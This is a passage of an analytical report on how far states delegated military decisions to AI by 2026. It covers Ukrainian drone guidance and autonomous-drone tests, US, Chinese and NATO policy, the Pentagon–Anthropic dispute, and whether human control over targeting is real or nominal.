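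The lower figure has better support. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who Axe reports became disillusioned with FPV drones, served with a Ukrainian team for six months from late 2024. By his count, 43% of the team's flights hit their targets, or between 20% and 30% if he included missions the team had called off. To raise the hit rate from 43% to 80%, guidance software would have to prevent 37 of every 57 failures. Lost links and steering errors would have to cause about two thirds of failures for that to be possible, because software can't fix a flat battery or a faulty fuse.

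An army has reason to adopt cheap guidance even if it improves accuracy much less than reported. Lyuba Shipovich, who runs the Ukrainian organisation Dignitas, told Kirichenko that AI targeting can add as little as 1,000 hryvnias, or about $25, to the price of a drone. If a $500 drone hits 40% of the time, each hit costs $1,250. With guidance, the drone would cost $525 and would need to hit only 42% of the time to keep the same cost per hit. At 80%, each hit would cost about $656.

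Reported success rates are even higher for interceptor drones, which attack other drones in the air. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* reports rates "as high as 95%" with AI assistance and attributes nearly 30% of aerial kills to interceptors. The outlet has links to the Ukrainian government, and 95% is evidently the best result rather than the usual one.

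More hits don't automatically mean more success in the war. An analyst quoted in *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, attributes Ukraine's better defence partly to improved use of drones, but much more to the way Ukraine now combines them with infantry and artillery.

### How results reach units and makers

Ukraine awards its drone units points for confirmed hits. A unit uploads video of a strike, officials check it, and the unit earns points based on the target. In spring 2025, a destroyed tank earned 40 points and a killed soldier earned six. Units exchange their points for drones and other equipment in an online marketplace, where they can choose between makers. The government can quickly change what pilots look for by changing how many points each kind of target is worth.

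The system can spread a good method even if no unit changes how it fights. Suppose two units start with 100 drones each, one using a method that hits 80% of the time and the other a method that hits 40%. If units receive each month's drones in proportion to their hits the month before, the better method's share rises from half to two thirds after one month and 80% after two. At that pace, a method would go from 10% to 90% of all drones in a little over six months. Among states, at the pre-1945 rate of state death, the same rise would take nearly 900 years.

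The real system must work more slowly, because units also get drones through ordinary supply and those in quiet sectors find fewer targets. But it is still a clear case of selection inside a surviving state, which this report counts as within-war learning.

Developers also learn from combat video. Kirichenko reports that OCHI, a Ukrainian non-profit, gathers video from more than 15,000 drone crews and has collected two million hours of it since 2022, which developers can use to train software to spot targets. Combat also exposes bad products. Viktor Sakharchuk, who runs Twist Robotics, told Kirichenko that poorly trained build-it-yourself kits flooded the front in 2024 and quickly failed. A company that sells directly to units learns about such failures much sooner than one that waits for a ministry to review a contract.

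Some of the learning in this war also depends on engineers at foreign companies, in countries at peace. Ukraine shares battlefield data with allied countries so they can train their software, and Tsvok described the war to Hunder as the place to find out "whether your system works". According to The Insider, Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, said in May 2026 that in return Ukraine gets autonomous systems developed faster.

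The points system rewards what a camera can confirm, so a unit whose presence keeps the enemy away for a week has little to upload. Stephen Rosen's work on wartime innovation would lead us to expect this weakness. The government has a similar measure for the war as a whole. Livingstone reports that Fedorov put Russian losses in the Donetsk region at 156 soldiers per square kilometre, and said that Russia could not advance further if it lost more than 200. If Russia passed that number and kept advancing, Ukraine would know it had relied on the wrong measure.

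### Two decisions, two sets of conditions

Sharman's five conditions for learning give different answers for steering a drone and for choosing its target.

| Condition | Steering the last stretch | Choosing the target |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent feedback | Met, since crews film many attacks every day | Mostly unmet, since such attacks are rare and some drones send back no video |
| Slow change | Partly met, since guidance works whichever frequencies the enemy jams | Uncertain, since the enemy can hide or disguise targets |
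| Clear causes | Mostly met, since the drone either stays on its target after losing the link or doesn't | Unmet, since someone has to find out what the drone attacked and whether it should have |
| Strong incentives | Met | Mixed, since soldiers want protection but also fear attacks on their own side |
| Easy reform | Met, since the software is cheap | Partly met, since the ministry could change its rule by order but soldiers would have to trust the result |

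If guidance doubles the hit rate from 40% to 80%, about two dozen attempts with each method would usually be enough to show it, and a busy crew could make that many in days. No comparable test exists for target choice, because a strike on the wrong target, such as an ambulance, can still count as a hit.

### Ten drones near Bakhmut

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told New Scientist in June 2026 about a test two years earlier. According to UNITED24 Media, ten quadcopters flew towards Russian positions near Bakhmut without a video link or any connection to an operator. Their software was meant to attack anything it found in a set area. Pilots later flew other drones there and found that the attack had hit a couple of Russian soldiers and one truck.

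Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) describes this, if true, as the most concrete confirmation yet that a machine killed someone by its own decision. But no one watched the attack, and other weapons used near the front line might have caused the damage. Kokhanovskyy also has a commercial interest, since he is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones that would need people only at the last step. He thinks Ukraine should relax its rules.

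The test provides little evidence about whether such drones work well. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) notes that it is unclear how the drones compared with human pilots. If three of the ten drones hit something, the true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%, so the drones could be useless or better than the ones Jajcay's team had.

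According to AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, Kokhanovskyy's company has not repeated the trial. InternetUA calls this unsurprising because sending out drones to attack anything in an area requires careful planning and risks killing civilians or the army's own soldiers.

### The rule on human approval in late 2026

In August 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry still prohibited fully autonomous operation and required a person to verify targets in the final stages, UNITED24 Media reported. It also reported that Ukraine had no official policy on AI-driven autonomous weapons. Both can be true if the ministry has a working rule, which would be easy to change, but the government has not decided how much autonomy it eventually wants to allow.

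Some soldiers agree with the rule. A drone pilot told Kirichenko that AI should help with targeting only after a person has identified the threat, and a soldier from another brigade said nobody should trust algorithms with human lives. A Ukrainian commander quoted by InternetUA said his pilots use only semi-autonomous systems, in which people always make the key decisions.

The rule has not stopped all testing. Meduza reports that Fedorov, by then out of office, said Ukrainian forces were testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently. No one had reported deaths from those attacks.

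The rule can also stay in place while people decide less. Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that the human in the loop is an illusion, because operators are almost always under pressure to defer to the machine's speed and authority. In October 2026, *«Знайшов – уразив»*, by Kuzakov and Martyshchenko, quoted a Ukrainian as saying that you might not see a target at all, while the AI sees it from a kilometre away and marks it with a square. A pilot who then approves the attack has verified the target, but the software found it and directed the pilot's attention to it.

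In September 2026, a year after he had described drones without AI, Zelenskyy warned that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as soon as 2027 (Kakissis, 2026, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*). ZN.UA's *Зеленський* reports that he wanted the war to end before that happened, and *Volodymyr Zelensky a déclaré à l'ONU que la guerre en Ukraine* quotes him as saying that the world must slow the process down.

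He was asking other governments to help end the war, so he had reason to make the danger sound close. His officials are a little more cautious about timing. Tsvok told Hunder that AI systems could eventually become too fast for the people who supervise them, and he expected a "war of operating systems" within three to five years if the fighting continued.

### Why delegation stopped short of choosing targets

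Terminal guidance removed much of the reason to let drones choose their own targets. Suppose jamming breaks the link to 50 of every 100 drones, 40 after the pilot has picked a target and 10 before. Terminal guidance could save up to 40 of those attacks. Letting drones choose their own targets could save only 10 more, and in those 10 nobody would have seen the target before the strike.

The harm a mistake does also depends on where the drone is. Near the front, small groups of soldiers from both armies hide in the same kind of ruins and woods, so a drone that attacks whatever it finds may attack its own side. Both armies' reported tests in 2026 were in areas the other side held, Russia's in Zaporizhzhia and Ukraine's in Crimea. A mistake there endangers civilians, but few of the attacker's own troops. If the risk to their own troops is what has limited delegation, drones that choose their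 own targets should spread first behind enemy lines and in air defence, and last in close fighting.

Autonomous weapons are also harder to learn from. A drone without a link to its operator sends back no video, so its unit can't easily prove a hit, earn points or tell the maker what went wrong. After the 2024 test, someone had to fly a second set of drones to see the results. Ukrainian experts got their best information about the Russian system from drones that had failed to explode.

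Law and outside opinion may have mattered too. Ukraine says it follows international humanitarian law, and it depends on foreign weapons and money, so it would have a lot to lose from a scandal over civilian deaths. It is hard to tell how much these concerns influence commanders. Russia has less foreign support to lose, which may be one reason it has tested such drones over a city.

### Learning, with some copying between enemies

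Within-war learning fits this case best. Both states survived, so the rise in delegation came from changes within them. It also followed the cycle that learning predicts. Jamming caused failures, units tried several remedies, bad kits failed in combat, and a version that worked spread within about two years. Delegation went furthest for the decision with the quickest feedback and was most limited in strategy, where software still only advises.

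Some of the change was imitation. Kirichenko writes that Ukraine turned to drones early because Russia had larger forces, forcing Russia to follow. Paul Scharre's point that governments can't easily compare each other's software is less true in a war, when weapons carrying one side's software keep landing on the other side's territory. Both armies can also buy the same commercial parts. The Insider reports that Ukrainian intelligence found the same type of Nvidia computer in a Russian cruise missile, made in March 2025, long after Western governments had restricted such exports. In Hoffman's model, all of this raises f, the ease of learning from a rival, and keeps the gap between the two sides small.

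Elimination explains very little here, although Russia's invasion could have ended Ukraine as a state. AI did not save Ukraine in the most dangerous period. Human pilots flew Ukraine's drones when it stopped the advance on Kyiv in 2022, and the country had survived three years of full-scale war before terminal guidance became common. Terminal guidance may be helping Ukraine hold out now, but the evidence doesn't show that Ukraine would have fallen without it.

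Comparing two armies at war with each other also can't show how fast they would have delegated in peacetime. AI improved quickly everywhere in these years, so some of the change might have happened without the war. States that are not fighting for survival, including those now copying what they see in Ukraine, are a better guide to the peacetime pace.

We don't yet know whether either army will keep its new methods in peacetime, because neither has been at peace since adopting them. Software and stockpiles would remain, and each side would have reason to prepare for another war with the other. But experienced pilots would go home, and without daily attacks there would be little new video. Guidance software trained on the vehicles and landscapes of 2026 could then become outdated without anyone noticing.

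Much of the testimony also comes from people with something to gain. Makers benefit if their products sound more autonomous than they are, and Ukraine has reason to publicise Russian autonomous attacks and play down its own. Russia may also have exaggerated. It claimed in 2023 to have added AI to the Lancet, another strike drone, but Frontliner found no real confirmation beyond promotional videos and Russian media reports. Statements that go against the speaker's interest, such as Kokhanovskyy's admission that his company never repeated its test, deserve more trust.

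## Delegation by states not fighting for survival

If war alone pushes armies to delegate to AI, we should expect states whose survival is not at stake to have delegated little by late 2026. If fear of a rival is enough, we should expect the United States, China and the European members of NATO, especially those near Russia, to have delegated a good deal.

These states have announced a great deal of spending on military AI and have given their officers software that recommends targets. There is much less evidence that they have let machines choose targets where people used to choose them.

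| | Spending and announcements | Tools that advise people | Authority given to machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | About $54 billion requested for autonomous warfare, and a new command planned for 2027 | Target recommendations, used in the war with Iran | Automatic defences, but no reported offensive weapon that chooses its own targets |
| China | AI an official military goal since 2020 | Contracts for analysis software, and research on simulations | Automatic ship defences, and little public evidence of anything further |
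| European NATO members | Britain plans to spend over £1 billion on a targeting network | NATO uses the same targeting software as the US | Automatic defences, with rules that keep people involved |

Most automatic defences are older than the current rivalry over AI, so they don't help decide between the theories. The Israeli Harpy drone, which could find and attack enemy radars by itself in the early 1990s, shows that a state can delegate an attack without being in a desperate war. But a radar is much easier to identify than a soldier, because it transmits a signal.

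### American money and American rules

The Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which works on buying drones in large numbers, began in late 2025 with $225 million. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* puts its 2027 budget request at roughly $54 billion, 240 times as much. A forecast quoted in the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* put global military spending on AI at $38.8 billion in 2028. The request and the forecast can't be measuring the same thing, and much of the $54 billion would presumably buy drones that people fly.

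In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that officials want it to start work by 1 October 2027. The command needs legislation, although according to the memo Hegseth can delegate existing authorities if Congress doesn't act. That would transfer authority between officials rather than to a machine.

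Hegseth named the project after Agincourt, where English longbowmen beat a larger French army in 1415. Vincent points out that France later won the war. France first created a standing army and built much better artillery, so Agincourt is a better example of a state learning from defeat than of one disappearing because it fell behind.

The main US rule on autonomy is the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* explains that this doesn't require a human in the loop. A person can study the area, decide to launch the weapon and then leave it to operate autonomously.

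The directive therefore doesn't ban autonomous weapons, but senior officials must review many of them before the military develops or fields them. A 2023 Pentagon statement to Breaking Defense implied that no weapon had yet gone through this review. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* interprets US policy as not currently authorising any fully autonomous offensive weapon, and says there are no known reports to the contrary. It also notes that the Pentagon has never stated this policy directly. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) says the Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons it has reviewed.

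Some American weapons could do more than their operators let them. Just Security gives the example of Anduril's Altius drone, which can find and track targets by itself. In a 2023 interview, Anduril's chief executive said that an operator still decided whether to attack. A change of policy could make such a drone autonomous without new engineering.

Policy is moving in that direction. In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, President Trump ordered the military to adopt AI faster and to update the directive within 90 days. As of early December, about three months after the deadline, the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version.

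Congress is considering rules that would restrict delegation to AI in some ways and encourage it in others. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a bill that would write the human-judgment requirement into law and require weapons to record how they selected targets, while also telling the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy. A House version would extend the directive to mission-planning software, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The directive currently covers mostly weapons, so a program that draws up a list of targets can fall outside it.

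The White House gives fear of rivals as its reason. In its June order, it complains that competitors kept deploying autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight" while bureaucracy held America back. Ross Coffman, a retired US general, told Schogol of Task & Purpose that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran all aim to replace people with AI and that the US does not.

Russia's tests over Ukraine support part of this, but the public evidence about China is much weaker. Fear can also lead people to exaggerate what a rival has done. A CSIS paper urges the US to experiment now because Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems", but it says earlier that no one has fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy and that Russia has come closest.

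### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran at the end of February 2026. Iran had no army that could occupy either country, so neither risked absorption, though Israeli leaders had long called Iran's nuclear programme a threat to Israel's existence.

The US used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which helps find targets. Wondrasek (2026) writes in *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* that Maven worked with Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, to recommend targets at scale. A Pentagon official quoted in Developments Today's *AI in the Kill Chain* said that people evaluate such recommendations and make the final decisions.

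Israel's best-documented use of similar tools is in Gaza. Wondrasek repeats reports that officers there spent about 20 seconds approving each target from a system called Lavender. Israel probably used software to help pick targets in Iran too, but we can't infer how carefully its officers checked those recommendations from its practice in Gaza, where it was fighting an armed group on its own border rather than a distant state.

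Project Maven began in 2017, so learning within the war can't explain why the US had these tools. The war may have strengthened their place in the military. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg made Maven a program of record, which gives it a regular place in the budget. In April the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine. Wondrasek, relying on a Bloomberg report, says the doctrine covers "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and presents these systems as a development from today's human-in-the-loop approach.

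Wondrasek concludes that the doctrine has already moved people from starting strikes to monitoring them, but the quoted words show only that planners now expect such systems. A doctrine that describes a system doesn't authorise a particular weapon. The Pentagon hasn't released the text, and dated drafts would help show whether the war led planners to add the quoted sentence. If the sentence was there before February, the war didn't produce it. If officers added it in March because approvals were holding up strikes, that would be within-war learning by a state in no danger.

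The war also gave officials a reason for caution. A strike hit an elementary school in Minab, reportedly killing about 120 children, and the Pentagon announced an investigation. Nobody has publicly established that an AI recommendation led to the strike. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports on a Washington hearing that September about whether people can keep up with AI targeting software.

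### China without a recent war

China hasn't fought a major war since 1979, so it should be the clearest test of whether delegation rises in peacetime. But outsiders can see less of China's practice than of any other great power's.

China's intentions are fairly clear. The Belfer Center says that in 2020 China officially made "intelligentization", the adoption of AI and other advanced technology, part of its plan to modernise the armed forces by 2035. Chinese law also obliges companies to help the state's security agencies when asked. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University have used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to generate military simulations, which can help officers plan but do not give a machine authority to fire.

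Official statements are more cautious. In a position paper presented at the United Nations in 2022, China called for safety and control in the military use of AI. In 2018 it had said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but its definition of them excluded almost any weapon a general would want. A weapon would qualify only if, among other things, nobody could stop it once it had started.

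*Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Ryan Fedasiuk and colleagues at Georgetown University, is probably the most careful study of purchases. It examined 343 AI-related contracts from 2020 and found that the Chinese military was buying autonomous vehicles, software for analysing intelligence, and tools for predicting when equipment would break. The contracts are now six years old, and they show what the military ordered but not what it lets the equipment decide.

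Fear of the United States could explain this record, but so could a wish to look like a leading military power. China's exercises would help distinguish these motives, because a government that fears defeat should test its systems against jamming and deception and fix what fails. Evidence that Chinese units secretly practised letting machines fire without approval would point more strongly to fear, because secret practice would win China no prestige.

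Some of the fear may be self-fulfilling. MINT Lab's *AI in War and by the Military*, a review of research, gives much weight to Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument that the US–China race to advanced AI is largely a Western story that could bring about the race it describes. Chinese leaders talk more about economic modernisation, and their formal statements favour limits on military AI. But public statements are weak evidence of military plans, and American ones also promise human oversight. Researchers could test the fear explanation by checking whether US programmes grow after new intelligence about Chinese weapons or after speeches and reports by other Americans.

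### Copying Ukraine

Several American and European programmes openly use Ukraine as a model. US Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told senators that Delta, Ukraine's battlefield software, connects "every single drone, every sensor, and every shooting platform" in one network, and contrasted it with America's fragmented systems. In May 2026 the Army brought manufacturers to Fort Carson for Operation Jailbreak, a sprint to get their equipment to exchange data.

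CSIS thinks the US is copying what Ukraine built without following the process that produced it. Volunteers started Delta in 2016 as a digital map for soldiers in the Donbas, and it grew as units asked for more. The Pentagon started with a plan to connect all its forces, and each service then built its own version. Some Army units told CSIS they were still struggling with poorly suited software on their Android devices. Ukraine could also build around new drones and sensors, while the US has to connect decades of older equipment.

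Britain announced in 2025 that it would spend more than £1 billion on a Digital Targeting Web to link sensors and weapons, and ministers cited lessons from Ukraine. NATO also uses Maven. The Belfer Center observes that smaller states can now license AI models they couldn't afford to build. States can easily imitate the leading state when its supplier will sell them the same product, and they don't need to examine a rival's software to do so.

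These programmes mostly speed up advice. In 2021 NATO adopted six principles for military AI, including that it should be lawful, explainable and governable. *The Standard We Have Yet to Choose*, published on the Australian Army website The Cove, compares the American requirement for human judgment with a British rule on human oversight from November 2024. European governments have been quicker to copy Ukraine's networks and drones than its tests of drones that choose their own targets. Ukraine itself officially restricts such drones.

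Lessons from another country's war explain the content of these programmes better than a desire for status does, because a network that moves data between units does little to impress other states. Governments probably paid attention to that war out of fear, since European states worry about Russia in a way they didn't before 2022.

Comparing states by their distance from Russia could help show whether they delegate to AI mainly because they fear attack or because they have learned from the war in Ukraine. If fear matters most, Estonia and Poland should delegate more decisions than Portugal and Spain, after allowing for wealth. If learning matters most, contact with Ukrainian units should predict delegation better than distance from Russia does. Denmark would be a useful case because it has paid for weapons made in Ukraine but does not border Russia.

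### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the dispute became public in February 2026. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defence work.

A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September (The Next Web, October 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*). In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional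 retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

The ruling concerned how much power a supplier may keep over software that the military uses, not whether machines may choose targets. But the two issues are connected. Jovana Davidovic, a military ethicist at the University of Iowa, told Small Wars Journal (2026) that the more autonomous a system is, the more its developers' decisions drive what happens. A company therefore has reason to want limits, though a government also has reason not to let the company set them.

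The June order made the government's position general policy. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable or block the use of an AI system that the military depends on. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, but can grant exceptions of up to a year.

Before these events, Johansen and Kruck had published a theory that fits them, in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation* (2025). They argue that governments depend on private experts and tend to leave them alone when technology changes quickly, but want control when rivalry between states is strong. If both pressures are strong, they expect governments to impose strict rules with penalties, even though the state may lose some of the experts' skill as a result. Labelling a leading AI company a security risk is an extreme example of accepting that loss.

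Even a government with no rivals might object to a supplier that tells it how to fight, so rivalry may not be the cause. Records of the Pentagon's plans would be the best evidence for deciding between the two explanations. If it planned a particular autonomous weapon because of China, fear would be the better explanation. If it had no such plan, the dispute was mainly about who gives orders. In both cases, the government has weakened one obstacle to later delegation.

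### An understanding that nobody wrote down

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (Voice of America, November 2026) reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, December 2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and that China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

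Even if both leaders meant what Bessent said, both countries could delegate much more and still keep the agreement, because being "involved" requires little. An officer who sends a drone to attack any armoured vehicle in a valley is involved in the decision. This could count as appropriate human judgment under the US directive, and the drone wouldn't be fully autonomous under China's 2018 definition as long as someone could call it back.

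Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*, written by American experts and published alongside companion glossaries by Chinese experts, defines terms as basic as "weapon" and "munition". The definitions are interim, and official policy overrides them. Negotiators who still need to compare such terms are not close to agreeing on a rule that inspectors could check.

The understanding is still some evidence about motives. If each government delegates because it fears that the other will, both gain from a promise to hold back, provided each believes the other. A leader who mainly wants to look responsible also gains from the promise, and can leave it vague. A written text with a shared definition would suggest that fear was the motive, since each side would be giving up something in return for safety. So would a change in behaviour, such as a stricter US directive that officials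 justified by Chinese restraint. If both countries' programmes continue as before, the promise was probably meant mainly to make their leaders look responsible.

### Is the adoption real?

Much of this adoption may be nominal. An army today could buy AI without changing how it fights, much as Chile's army came to look Prussian without fighting like the Prussian army. Congress must approve the new US command and its funding. In 2025 the Government Accountability Office, the US audit agency, recommended that the Pentagon develop a framework to guide investment in its plan for connecting its forces and to measure progress, as Fujimoto and Benz note. Without a way to measure progress, the Pentagon can't easily tell whether the plan is working.

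The strongest evidence that states delegate to AI even when they are not fighting for survival is that the Pentagon's Maven software recommended targets in a real war. CSIS, which criticizes most of the Pentagon's efforts, calls Maven "real software people actually use". Purchases also matter because a new order could give drones like the Altius more authority.

Human control may also be nominal, in which case official rules understate delegation. An officer who spends 20 seconds on each recommended strike could approve 1,000 in about five and a half hours. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take nearly 170 hours. If 100 of the recommendations are wrong, a careful officer might catch 80 and a hurried one only 10. Both officers approve every strike that goes ahead, but the hurried officer leaves most of the decisions to the software.

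An army could measure this by recording how long officers take to review a recommendation and how often they reject one, and by planting false targets in exercises to see who notices. The records the Senate bill would require could supply part of this information for autonomous weapons. Congress would have to extend the requirement to software like Maven, which only makes recommendations.
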